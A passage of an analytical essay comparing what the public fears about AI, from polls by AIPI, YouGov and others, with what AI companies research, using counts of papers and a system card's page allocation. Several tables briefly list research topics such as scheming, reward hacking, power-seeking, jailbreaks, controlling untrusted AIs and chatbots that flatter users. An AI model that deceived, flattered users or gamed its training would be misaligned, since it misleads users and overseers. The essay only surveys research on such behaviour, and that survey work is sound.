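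AIPI worded most of its policy questions as choices between two options. The table shows five of these questions and leaves out respondents who were not sure.

| Choice | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails for advanced AI, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Guardrails, or a temporary ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
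| No new local data centres, or data centres without AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| No new local data centres, or data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

Support for a ban on more powerful AI is 63% or 21%, depending on the alternative. Neither figure shows how many people would choose a ban if guardrails and no regulation were also options. AIPI writes that it paired each option "against its strongest objection", but the no-regulation option mentions no benefit, such as faster innovation or cheaper products, while the guardrails option includes stopping AI from creating bioweapons and evading human control.

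Other questions in the survey give both sides, and support for oversight is usually lower in those questions. When AIPI told respondents that critics feared government influence over private companies and slower AI development, 59% supported government safety testing and 23% opposed it. The policy also differed from those in the other questions, so the criticism may not fully explain the lower figure.

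AIPI's wording seems unlikely to have created the majority for caution, because pollsters with no stake in regulation also find it. In April 2026, 75% of YouGov's respondents wanted AI to be more regulated and 4% wanted it less regulated. On decisions about deadly force, 53% trusted US military leaders more and 3% trusted the military's AI systems more. In 2023, YouGov also tested three versions of a question on pausing some AI development for six months. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% when the question cited technology leaders who wanted a pause, and 60% when it also cited their critics. The one-sided version raised support by four points, far too few to turn a minority into a majority of 84%.

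In 2023 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) paid YouGov to repeat some of its poll questions word for word and got similar results. This is reassuring about the people AIPI recruits through online opt-in panels, but a leading question would bias the answers in both samples. The same limitation applies to the early 2026 polls in AIPI's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), where 81% preferred guardrails to no regulation, both in closely contested House districts and in states with competitive Senate races.

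AIPI has asked people to rate a set of harms once, in its first poll. AI Impacts reports that of seven possible risks, voters were most concerned about "AI being used to hack your personal data", at 81%. AIPI did not include this among the findings in its press release. None of the 35 questions in the June 2026 survey asks people to rate or rank harms, and the guardrails in the main policy choices concern extreme risks. AIPI's polls are therefore decent evidence that voters want advanced AI kept under control, but they can't show that voters care more about this than about fraud or privacy.

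### What people raise in their own words

YouGov came closest to asking people what they worry about without giving them a list. From April 15 to 30, 2026, it had an AI system interview 1,184 adults in the US and 1,263 in the UK. The system asked what they would want to say to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies, and followed up on their answers for up to 12 questions. YouGov then used AI to sort the conversations into themes.

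The most common theme was everyday usefulness in the American interviews (63%) and help with routine tasks and work in the British ones (53%). The most common worry in both countries was the reliability of information, which ranked second overall. The table shows some of these themes alongside the concern ratings from YouGov's survey of Americans in the same month.

| Harm | Rated very or somewhat concerning, US | Theme raised in interviews, US | Theme raised in interviews, UK |
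|---|---|---|---|
| False information | 81% (deepfakes) | Second most common theme | Second most common theme |
| Job loss | 76% | 29% | 31% |
| Privacy | 81% | 21% | 18% |
| Catastrophe | 45% (end of the human race) | 20% | 26% |

Privacy drops the most in the ranking. Americans rate it far above extinction, but they were about equally likely to bring up either subject in an imagined conversation, and the British were more likely to bring up catastrophe than privacy. Perhaps people recognise privacy as a worry as soon as they see it but have grown used to it. Or the imagined audience may have affected the answers, since the head of an AI company is a natural person to warn about AI escaping control.

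The catastrophe theme also covers much more than extinction. It includes weapons and, in the UK, military use. In the American quotation YouGov chose to illustrate it, the respondent says only that AI may change society more than the Industrial Revolution, nuclear power and the internet combined. The shares who talked about human extinction must therefore be smaller than the theme's 20% and 26%, but YouGov doesn't report them.

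People who raised the theme came back to it about six times each, by YouGov's count, and among Americans it had the most negative tone of all 13 themes. The interviewer based its follow-up questions on what people had said, so it may have prompted some of these returns.

The interviews show what comes to mind for people willing to chat with an AI system about AI, and YouGov warns that these people don't represent either country. People who avoid AI are probably missing. In YouGov's ordinary survey that month, 26% of Americans said they never used AI tools. The interviews were also partly prompted, because the opening message suggested that people talk about their experiences of using AI and their "hopes and concerns for the future".

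### AI against other political issues

AI ranks lowest when people weigh it against all the other issues they care about. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports the magazine's poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between May 29 and June 3. In it, 27% thought human extinction because of AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all those polled thought extinction was likely and did not put AI in their top two.

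By subtraction, about 2% of voters both expected AI to wipe out humanity and ranked it among their top two issues. Roughly one in 14 people who expected extinction ranked AI that high, compared with about one in 18 of everyone else. These fractions are rough because the percentages are rounded, but expecting extinction seems to have made hardly any difference to whether people treated AI as a political priority.

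The poll doesn't show that people don't care about extinction, since they may care but think it is a long way off or that no politician can do much about it. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then shift quickly. He compares it to the end of Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights in the US. He says polls showed that overturning Roe was unpopular, but it wasn't clear how badly this would hurt Republicans until it happened.

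Other polls rank AI similarly. Blue Rose Research placed it 29th of 39 issues in early 2026, although its importance had grown more over the previous year than that of any other issue. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that the economy, health care and the war with Iran led voters' priorities before the November midterm elections. In an AP-NORC survey described in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), the economy and living costs came well ahead of AI. On election day, about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026), which leaves about three in ten for all other issues, including AI.

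An issue can rank low even when most people are concerned about it. In a 2023 Fox News poll that AI Impacts lists, 56% of respondents were concerned about AI, but it ranked 13th out of 16 issues. The separate poll that EconoTimes cites found 72% opposed to an AI data centre in their own community. People can feel strongly about a data centre near their home without thinking of AI as a national issue.

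Issue rankings also understate some worries about AI more than others. A voter who fears losing a job to AI can reasonably answer "the economy", and one who blames data centres for a high electricity bill can answer "the cost of living". Blue Rose Research argues that voters see AI and living costs as a single threat. That claim suits the populist messages it recommends, but it is plausible for job loss. A voter who fears human extinction has no similar issue to name instead of AI. The 6% in The Argument's poll may therefore understate how much voters care about AI's economic effects, but is less likely to understate the priority they give to extinction.

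### Which findings survive a change of format

False information ranks high both when people rate concerns and when they describe their worries in their own words, so it is the strongest candidate for the public's leading worry about AI. Job loss also remains a main worry in both cases, while the evidence for privacy comes much more from ratings. No everyday harm has yet made AI a leading political issue.

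How common the fear of catastrophic AI risk is depends on what counts as fear. In The Argument's poll, a minority of people expect extinction, and even fewer pick AI as one of its most likely causes. But just under half of Americans have some concern about extinction, and large majorities want AI regulated and under human control. Public opinion is best described as widespread mild concern, with a smaller group who think the worst is likely and very few who treat it as a political priority.

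People gave low priority to AI as a whole, so the ranking can't show that they want companies to work on fraud or job loss instead of loss of control. To find that out, a pollster would have to ask people to divide a fixed research budget between everyday and catastrophic harms, and none of these polls did. It would take experiments to test whether worry about one kind of harm reduces worry about the other.

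## Counts of the companies' research papers

The AI companies don't publish how they divide their research budgets between everyday and catastrophic harms, so researchers have counted the companies' papers instead. Few of the papers deal with everyday harms or with a particular catastrophe. Most describe a method, such as a better way to train a model or to examine its inner workings.

### Methods in the companies' safety papers

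Delaney and colleagues made the most detailed count of company papers, but it stops in July 2024, so it is now mainly of historical interest. They looked at everything Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had posted on their websites since January 2022. They also searched a preprint server for papers with certain safety terms in the title and a first author from one of the three companies. They kept the 80 papers that could help prevent large-scale accidents or misuse, and assigned each to the category that fit best.

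| Category | Papers | What the research tries to do |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 (39%) | Train models on people's judgements, even when people struggle to judge the output |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 (24%) | Translate the numbers inside a model into concepts people can understand |
| Robustness | 10 (13%) | Keep models reliable when they meet unusual inputs or deliberate attacks |
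| Safety evaluations | 9 (11%) | Test whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as designing weapons |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 (4%) | Find out whether models try to gain power or resources, and prevent it |
| Honest AI | 3 (4%) | Get models to report their information and reasoning accurately |
| Safety by design | 2 (3%) | Invent kinds of AI that are safer from the start, for instance with mathematical proofs |
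| Unlearning | 2 (3%) | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 (1%) | Build models with faults such as deceptiveness on purpose, to test remedies |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Prevent harm from AI systems interacting with each other |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | Limit the damage a model can do even if it has harmful aims |

The two largest categories contain 50 of the 80 papers, and both cover techniques that can serve many purposes. Delaney and colleagues give the example of a 2024 interpretability paper by Templeton and colleagues, who found where a language model stores concepts such as bias, unsafe code, deception and power-seeking. They also showed that strengthening or weakening a concept changes how the model behaves. A company might one day use this to reduce discrimination or to catch a model that deceives its developers, but Templeton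 and colleagues showed only that such uses were plausible.

The categories of safety evaluations, power-seeking, unlearning and model organisms each concern a particular danger more directly. Together they contain 15 papers, just under a fifth of the total. The three papers on honest AI come closest to a common public worry, because the category includes work on chatbots that repeat popular misconceptions or tell users what they want to hear.

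The small numbers are not very reliable. Delaney and colleagues corrected an earlier version after a fault in their code left out relevant papers. The corrected version still gives two totals for interpretability, 19 in the main results and 17 in a passage that lists 12 of them as Anthropic's. The categories add up to 80 only if the total is 19. With either total, Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, so the 24% shouldn't be taken as typical of all three companies.

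The zero counts are also misleading. DeepMind had a team working on game theory and interactions between AI systems, and its researchers had published Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation. Delaney and colleagues explain that their count left out such papers because, for example, the first author was from elsewhere or the title lacked the right keywords.

Strauss and colleagues used a much larger sample, from January 2020 to March 2025. They collected papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities, mostly through OpenAlex, an open database of research. They took papers from OpenAlex that mentioned a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer", and they counted all research on Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. This gave 9,439 papers on generative AI. To find the ones about safety and reliability, they searched for 23 terms, including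 "safety", "bias", "risk" and "testing", which removed about half of the papers. They then used a language model to filter out about two-thirds of the rest. Of the 1,178 papers left, 383 came from the companies, or 255 when each company is credited in proportion to its share of a paper's authors.

The language model also sorted the safety papers into eight categories. Company papers were concentrated in two of them, alignment and "testing and evaluation", while research on ethics and bias came mostly from universities. Strauss and colleagues describe the companies' focus as pre-deployment research, which studies a model under laboratory conditions. Post-deployment research studies its effects once people use it. They had two language models examine the testing papers more closely and found that only about 15–35% dealt substantively with systems in use. The proportion was about the same for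 companies and universities, so both favor laboratory work in this category.

### Company papers on high-risk uses and harms

Strauss and colleagues also searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers for eight high-risk uses and harms. After the adjustment for authorship, 67 of the 1,527 company papers matched (4%), compared with 217 of the 3,578 university papers (6%). The table gives some of their search terms and the number of papers in each area.

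| Area | Some of the search terms | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Hallucinations, coding errors, factual error | 24 | 28 |
| Medical | Hospital, clinician, health insurance | 9 | 53 |
| Finance | Finance, financial | 9 | 36 |
| Misinformation | Misinformation, disinformation, spam, phishing | 8 | 53 |
| Disclosure | Model cards, audits, testing standards | 7 | 15 |
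| Behavioural | Sycophancy, addictive, persuasion, reward hacking | 6 | 16 |
| Commercial | Advertisements, marketing, hiring | 5 | 16 |
| Copyright | Copyright law, dataset licensing, data attribution | 2 | 3 |

The 4% is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, not of their safety papers, which make up a sixth of the total. Strauss and colleagues report the share of papers in each area that also count as safety research, which ranges from 18% in finance to 94% in copyright. If the same shares apply to company papers alone, about 32 of the companies' 255 safety papers, or roughly one in eight, fall into one of the eight areas. That share is still low, but it is about three times the 4%.

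The companies do best on accuracy, the subject of more than a third of their papers in the table. About 1.6% of their generative AI papers are on accuracy, twice the universities' share. Inaccurate information is also one of the public's leading worries, so the companies' research matches the polls fairly well on this topic. The companies lag behind universities on misinformation. Universities publish more than six papers on it for every company paper, though they publish only 2.3 times as many papers overall.

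The search terms that Strauss and colleagues list omit or barely cover several of the public's other main worries. None refers to deepfakes or unemployment, and the only ones related to scams are "phishing" and "spam", which count as misinformation. "Hiring" is on the list, but a paper that mentions it is more likely to be about software that screens job applicants than about people losing their jobs to AI. Privacy is part of one of their eight safety categories but isn't one of the high-risk areas. The 4% therefore doesn't measure how much the companies study the harms that people fear most.

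The finding on addiction is weak for the same reason. Strauss and colleagues report that none of the behavioural papers covered addiction or people's relationships with chatbots. But a paper about loneliness or emotional dependence would have matched only if its title or abstract contained a term such as "addictive" or "persuasion". The behavioural total may also overstate research on users, since it includes papers on reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in how its training is scored, and this is often a problem inside the laboratory.

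Google DeepMind accounts for 969 of the 1,527 papers, compared with 64 each for OpenAI and Meta and 62 for Anthropic, so the combined figures mostly reflect Google DeepMind's research. Even if Anthropic or OpenAI devoted ten times as large a share of its papers to misinformation as Google DeepMind, the combined figure would hardly change. Meta's total is probably too low because Strauss and colleagues didn't collect papers from its website.

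Some of the published numbers also disagree. The number of university papers on medicine is 57 in the text and 53 in the table. The companies have 1,527 papers on generative AI in one table and 1,272 in another, under the heading "All Generative AI". The difference of 255 is exactly the number of company safety papers, and the universities' two totals also differ by the number of university safety papers. The second table probably omits the safety papers from this row, despite its heading. If so, 1,527 is the right total and the 4% figure is still correct.

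### Conference papers from the whole field

The preference for methods is just as strong outside the companies. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) covers 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language technology and AI ethics. The papers come from the whole field, so they don't show what companies do specifically. Silva and Oduro mainly studied how safety research treats racism, especially harm to Black people, but they also recorded each safety paper's topic and whether it mentions harm to anyone.

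A language model classified every paper as safety, ethics, reliability or other, based on its title and abstract. A second, more detailed reading removed papers in which safety or ethics was only a side issue. This left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. Safety grew from 34 papers in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), with the sharpest rise between 2023 and 2024. Ethics stayed at around 5–7% of accepted papers, and safety narrowly overtook it in 2025.

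| Main subject of safety paper | What researchers do | Papers | Share that mention harm to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Study how models work inside | 761 | 2% |
| Red-teaming | Attack models to find their weaknesses | 422 | 22% |
| Alignment training | Train models to behave as intended | 398 | 17% |
| Adversarial robustness | Make models harder to attack | 127 | 7% |
| Safeguards | Build filters and other protections | 124 | 8% |
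| Scalable oversight | Help people supervise work that is hard to check | 113 | 5% |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | Test models for harmful or biased output | 91 | 26% |
| Scheming, dangerous capabilities, control and biological risk | Study catastrophic dangers directly | 28 | Not reported |

Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of the safety papers. In 2020, more than half of the safety papers were about how models work. By 2025, most were about attacking models or restricting what they can do. This newer work is more closely related to misuse, but often not to a particular kind of misuse. The most frequent terms for harm in safety abstracts include "harmful", "attacks", "outputs" and "jailbreak". A jailbreak is a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and it could help with a scam or a terrorist attack.

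Only 246 safety papers (11%) mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. One sentence in the abstract was enough for a paper to count, but Silva and Oduro did not count mentions of catastrophic risk alone or vague references to harmful content. A paper that mentions only human extinction therefore counts as mentioning no harm to people, so the 11% measures attention to everyday harms. The ethics figure is high partly because they defined ethics papers as research on harms that AI causes to people and groups. Even so, the safety figure is very low for such an easy test, and it hardly changed as the field grew.

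The low number of papers on catastrophic dangers is more surprising. Of the 2,182 papers, 28 (1.3%) cover these dangers: 14 on scheming and deception, 11 on dangerous-capability evaluations, two on control and one on biological risk. Silva and Oduro comment that the catastrophic risks motivating the field's public case are "almost absent from its peer-reviewed output".

That conclusion is right about these conferences, but 28 is an undercount of the research. Silva and Oduro assigned each paper only one main subject, so a paper that uses interpretability to detect deception may be counted under interpretability. They also left out workshops, preprints, company reports and the special conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where many tests of dangerous capabilities are likely to appear.

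Companies seem to pay much more attention to these dangers than the wider field does. Of the 80 papers that Delaney and colleagues collected, 12 (15%) are about safety evaluations or power-seeking, compared with 1.3% in the wider field. The categories don't match exactly and the company sample is small, but the gap is too large for the categories alone to explain. Much of it probably comes from where people publish, since Delaney and colleagues searched company websites and preprints, which Silva and Oduro excluded.

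Safety and ethics papers also rely on different evidence. Almost all safety papers (94%) use automated measurements, such as a model's score on a standard test. About 1% of safety papers gather data from human participants, compared with about 10% of ethics papers, and 0.8% use evidence from deployed systems, compared with about 5% of ethics papers. Researchers can't easily tell from a standard test whether a chatbot makes people lonelier or whether its mistakes cost them money. Having so little evidence from users may limit what safety researchers can learn about everyday harms, even when they want to study them.

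### How sorting rules create part of the gap

All these results depend on what the researchers counted as safety. Delaney and colleagues included only research relevant to large-scale risks, which ruled out some work on unlearning. This technique first became popular as a way to remove information about individuals from a model, partly because European law gives people a right to have their data erased. Delaney and colleagues counted papers about removing dangerous knowledge, for instance about biological weapons, but not papers about removing personal data, although they note that AI companies had published some. They also left out tests for hate speech, stereotypes and privacy violations, which they describe as a large body of work. Their results have no privacy category, so they can't show whether the companies studied privacy.

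Silva and Oduro took their definition of safety from the companies' safety frameworks and from research agendas in the field. Papers on social bias in language models therefore usually count as ethics, as do papers on protecting privacy during training. A paper on extracting private data from a language model counts as safety, so two papers on the same leak can be classified differently if one presents a defence and the other demonstrates an attack.

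Roytburg and Miller used a broader definition of safety that includes robustness, uncertainty and checks on narrow systems. Silva and Oduro compared the two approaches by matching papers that appear in both collections. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety, Silva and Oduro put only 27% under safety in their first reading. They put 31% under reliability, 32% under general machine learning and 10% under ethics. The match was much higher for ethics, at 81%.

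Roytburg and Miller found almost equal numbers of safety and ethics papers between 2020 and 2025, while Silva and Oduro found nearly twice as many ethics papers as safety papers over the same years. A disagreement this large can reverse a conclusion about which field is crowding out the other, so anyone making such a claim has to say which definition they are using.

The definitions are only part of the explanation. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their rules classify most research on race as ethics, so they also ran checks that don't depend on the label. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Among the 91 papers on harm and trustworthiness evaluations, a category that explicitly includes biased output, none treats race as an important topic.

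They also found that researchers describe racial harm as an ethics problem even when a safety measure causes it. Several papers report that toxicity filters, hate-speech detectors or alignment training harm minority users, especially speakers of African American English. I think this is better evidence of a blind spot than the 11% figure, because the failures are in the safety researchers' own products.

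### Everyday harms in ethics research

Even if everyday harms usually count as ethics, ethics research follows the public's worries only in part. Silva and Oduro put 1,778 of the 4,226 ethics papers (42%) under fairness and discrimination. But bias came last of the 15 AI harms on YouGov's list, and last of seven among the public in Pew Research Center's survey. Academics may have good reasons to study discrimination more than the average person worries about it.

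Privacy matches the public's fears much better, with 949 papers (22%). Misinformation and public discourse account for only 187 (4%), and "labour and data work" for 58 (1%). The labour category probably includes many papers about the people who label training data, so even fewer would be about workers losing their jobs to AI. None of the ethics or safety categories is specifically for fraud, impersonation or emotional dependence on chatbots. If a company moved half its safety researchers into ethics and had them study what academics study, it would do far more research on bias and privacy but not much more on scams or jobs.

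Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the risks covered in 1,775 papers from two ethics conferences with those in 1,780 safety papers, some of which they collected from the websites of safety labs and individual researchers. One of the two researchers labelled each paper with up to three risks and up to three remedies. The risks found mostly in ethics papers include software that manages workers, automated decisions that people can't appeal, and AI's effects on the climate. Those found mostly in safety papers include AI systems that improve themselves, collusion between AI agents, and models whose stated reasoning doesn't match how they reached an answer.

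Safety and ethics researchers now both study malicious use. Ethics researchers have started to study jailbreaks, which used to be a safety topic, and some have worked on deepfakes that impersonate people. Impersonation was the public's top concern in Pew's survey, so a comparison with the polls has to count papers on misuse from both fields. Otherwise it would miss either the ethics papers on the subject or the safety papers that might help to prevent impersonation.

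But the few papers that combine the two fields rarely deal with attacks or misuse. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only 59 such papers. About 31% discuss moral reasoning, such as whose values a model should follow, compared with 10% of papers that ignore the other field. None of the 59 deals with making models resistant to attack, while 20% of the papers that ignore the other field do. So far the two fields have mostly worked together on questions of values, though fraud also looks like an obvious subject for joint work, since it takes technical knowledge to block misuse and social research to learn how victims are affected.

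### Newer counts of company websites

Two counts from 2026 cover what companies publish on their own websites. One, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, is an informal count of 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publication list. A language model classified each item by its title as safety, capabilities or something else. The safety share fell at Anthropic between 2021 and 2025, rose at OpenAI between 2016 and 2025, and rose slightly at DeepMind, whose list starts only in 2023.

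The decline in Anthropic's share is striking for a company with a reputation for safety, but it doesn't show that Anthropic does less safety research. The share would also fall if product teams posted more often, a possibility noted in the analysis. Anthropic also publishes alignment research on a separate blog, and leaving that out would lower its share further. The 86 posts over five years average about 17 a year, so a few product announcements can change the trend. The analysis also doesn't separate everyday from catastrophic harms.

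*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) examined the language in 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 180 of its publications, covering December 2015 to July 2025. Only 16 of the articles (3.8%) contained "ethics" or a related word, compared with 31 of the publications (17.2%). In 2024, the articles used "safe" or "safety" 687 times, "risk" 386 times and "ethics" seven times. Of the 52 research articles that OpenAI tagged "Ethics & Safety", only seven used the word "ethics" in the text.

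The study is good evidence that OpenAI prefers to talk about safety, especially to the general public, but much weaker evidence about what OpenAI researches. A team can work on fraud or biased output without using the word "ethics", and "safety" in a company article can mean protecting children as well as preventing catastrophes. Mentions of "safety" may also have risen partly because there were more articles, since Wilfley and colleagues report total mentions per year rather than mentions per article.

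Their results show how word counts can mislead. The word "policy" appeared 143 times in OpenAI's 2017 articles, more than in any other year, but mostly as a technical term rather than a reference to regulation. In reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), a policy is the rule by which a system chooses its next action. The article with the most mentions of ethics announced the appointment of a compliance officer, and the word appeared only in the description of his previous job. Strauss and colleagues relied on keywords to find papers on high-risk uses, so they could have included irrelevant papers and missed relevant ones.

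The counts depend as much on the choice of documents as on the choice of words. For OpenAI, the informal count covers 59 posts, Strauss and colleagues credit the company with 64 papers after adjusting for authorship, and Wilfley and colleagues examined 604 documents. None of the counts in this section includes papers from 2026, and the models and the companies have changed a great deal since the periods the counts cover.

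Strauss and colleagues, Delaney and colleagues, and Silva and Oduro all left out system cards, so their three counts of research papers exclude tests that companies report only in those cards.

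## Which harms the system cards test for

AI companies do more about everyday harms than their research papers suggest. The system cards that Anthropic and OpenAI published in September 2026 report tests on self-harm, eating disorders and child safety. But Anthropic's card has no section on privacy, job losses or emotional reliance on chatbots, and most of its pages cover alignment, dangerous capabilities and the model's general performance.

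### Threats named in model documents

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched for named threats in documents about seven model families: OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, xAI's Grok and DeepSeek's models. The documents cover 29 releases from 2022 to 2025 and include system cards, technical reports, research articles and a few blog posts. They searched by keyword, then read the matching passages to check that each word had the relevant meaning. They counted a threat as considered if the document discussed it, described tests for it or stated an intention to reduce it.

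Discrimination and hate speech were a main concern from the start. Violent, sexual and illegal content and malicious use also appeared early, and cyberattacks and CBRN weapons received more attention in the last two years. Most developers also dealt with factual errors. Few discussed deskilling (losing one's own abilities by handing tasks to AI) or addiction to chatbots, even though a company could meet the standard by discussing a threat without testing for it.

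The keywords make the result less certain. The search for deskilling used only "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation", so it would miss a passage about students who never learn to write an essay. The list of documents also ends too early to include some relevant work. It has the GPT-5 system card from August 2025 but not the October addendum, in which OpenAI introduced a test for emotional reliance. Chalkidis and Søgaard call their findings a baseline rather than an exhaustive census.

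They ran a similar search on the titles and abstracts of papers at the leading conferences on machine learning and language technology. More than 2,000 papers matched a safety term in 2025, about 12% of the total, up from about 600 (9%) in 2022. But only 10 of that year's roughly 18,000 papers dealt with cognitive or mental health. Across all four years, they found no papers on deskilling and two on addiction, one about software that suggests breaks to its users and the other calling for regulation of highly personalised AI.

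There were too many papers to check by hand, so Chalkidis and Søgaard used narrower search terms, such as "child abuse" instead of "child". This avoids false matches but misses more relevant papers. Even if there were ten times as many relevant papers as they found, those would be about 0.6% of the papers. Studies of users may also appear at other conferences, but Chalkidis and Søgaard found a similar pattern at one that welcomes critical and human-centred research. Factual errors and misinformation were the dominant safety topic there.

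The results support the claim that companies overlooked deskilling and addiction up to 2025. They don't show whether companies also overlooked two of the public's other main worries, because neither search included privacy, jobs or the environment.

### Social-impact tests by developers and outsiders

A keyword search can't distinguish well between a thorough test and a passing mention. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, graded the amount of detail instead. They examined what developers published with 186 model releases, along with 248 sources that came out after a release, 211 of them entirely by outsiders. They scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven dimensions:

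- 0 if it contained no evaluation
- 1 for a vague statement, such as that the developer checks for bias
- 2 for a concrete result with little about the method
- 3 for enough detail to understand the test and put the result in context

The criteria for environmental impact and financial cost differed slightly in that they gave some credit for technical details a reader could use to estimate them. To check the scoring, two people independently graded a sample of 390 items and gave the same score for 85% of them.

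The table shows how many of the 186 releases came with no information on each dimension, and the average scores of four companies.

| Dimension | Releases with nothing reported | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 1.22 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.47 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.29 |
| Unequal performance for different groups | 65% | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 1.18 |
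| Environmental costs | 59% | 0.00 | 1.13 | 2.75 | 0.29 |
| Privacy and data protection | 83% | 0.11 | 1.27 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 0.22 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Conditions of data workers and moderators | 92% | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

Of the four, Google has the highest overall average at 1.30, which is not much better than a vague mention, and Anthropic has the lowest at 0.51. xAI scored zero on every dimension.

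The privacy row matters most for a comparison with the polls, because privacy is one of the public's main worries and five in six releases came with no information about it. The row mainly covers models memorising or leaking personal data, not government surveillance.

The other dimensions match the public's worries less well. The labour dimension is about the people who label data and moderate content, not people who might lose their jobs to AI. Reuel and colleagues left out effects on society, such as inequality, because these depend on how people use a model. They included no dimension for fraud or emotional reliance. They also excluded biological weapons and other catastrophic risks, so their scores can't show whether companies report on those risks in more detail.

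Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for outside evaluations. This comparison makes developers look worse than a fair one would, because outside studies entered the sample by having evaluated at least one of the seven subjects, while developers received a zero for every subject they omitted. For bias, the published figures imply that developers averaged about 0.7 across all releases but about 2.1 across the third of releases that reported anything on it. Skipping subjects altogether seems to be a bigger problem among developers than describing tests badly.

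Outside researchers can't fill all of these gaps. Reuel and colleagues found no outside evaluations of working conditions for data workers and moderators, because only the companies know whom they hired and on what terms. Energy use is also hard to estimate without a company's own data.

Outsiders don't often check the companies' other results either. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results on 635 benchmarks, or standard tests, of all kinds. For 98% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time, so a single score in a system card is weaker evidence than its precision suggests.

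#### Changes over time

The reports on social impacts became less detailed between 2022 and 2025. The average score across all seven dimensions was 1.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.28 for those released in the second quarter of 2025. It rose to 0.66 in the following quarter, mainly because reporting on bias, sensitive content and privacy improved. Environmental reporting didn't recover, and its average score fell from 2.25 to 0.18 over the three years.

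These averages are shaky because the sample includes only four models from the third quarter of 2022 and 11 from the third quarter of 2025, often from different developers. Comparisons within a company are better evidence. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample, and Reuel and colleagues found similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

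They also interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit developers in September 2025. One person at a company said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said the company played down bias because of the political climate. Another thought companies had stopped reporting on the environment to avoid looking bad. Several interviewees said sensitive content received more attention, partly because it is easier to measure and partly because offensive output can damage a company's reputation.

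Some interviewees blamed a lack of good tests rather than a lack of interest. That explanation is plausible for working conditions but not for the environment, because companies used to publish environmental figures and then stopped. Ten anonymous interviews can't show how common any of these motives is.

### Space in Anthropic's system card

Both studies end in 2025, and system cards have grown since. The contents list of Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is detailed enough to show how many pages each subject gets. The page counts below run from the start of one section to the start of the next, and they include a subject only if a heading names it. The total from the introduction to the start of the appendix is 195 pages. Anthropic has since released a newer model with its own card, so these figures describe its practice in September 2026.

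| Subject | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 52 | 27% |
| General capabilities | 40 | 21% |
| Welfare of the model | 27 | 14% |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 16 | 8% |
| Cyberattacks | 14 | 7% |
| Bias, including political bias | 5 | 3% |
| Suicide, self-harm and eating disorders | 4 | 2% |
| Child safety | 2 | 1% |
| Elections | 2 | 1% |
| Emotional reliance | No heading | 0% |
| Privacy | No heading | 0% |
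| Jobs | No heading | 0% |

The remaining 33 pages cover topics such as agent safety, AI that does AI research, and general tests with harmful requests. No heading mentions radiological or nuclear weapons.

Bias, mental health, child safety and elections together take up 13 pages, or 7% of the card. Alignment gets four times as much space, and model welfare gets twice as much. Chalkidis and Søgaard criticize a similar imbalance. They note that Anthropic has let some models end conversations to protect the models' welfare, but that developers have no comparable measures to protect users from overuse.

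The rule is strict, and some everyday harms appear under other headings. The tests with harmful requests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. The areas the card mentions include illegal drugs, violent extremism, and tracking and surveillance, which is relevant to privacy. Two more pages cover AI agents that run propaganda campaigns, two cover models that mislead users, and one covers factual errors. Including all of these brings everyday harms to 23 pages, or 12%.

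Page counts are also a poor measure of effort. A test with many charts fills more pages than one with a single table, and a company may repeat an established test with little work but spend months on a new one. But layout alone is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 23 pages versus 52.

The lack of a heading for jobs is easier to defend, because nobody can find out by questioning a model before release whether it will put people out of work. The most relevant part of the card is five pages under general capabilities on how well the model performs professional work, including legal tasks. A reader worried about jobs could learn something from them, although a high score on a legal benchmark doesn't mean that law firms will hire fewer people.

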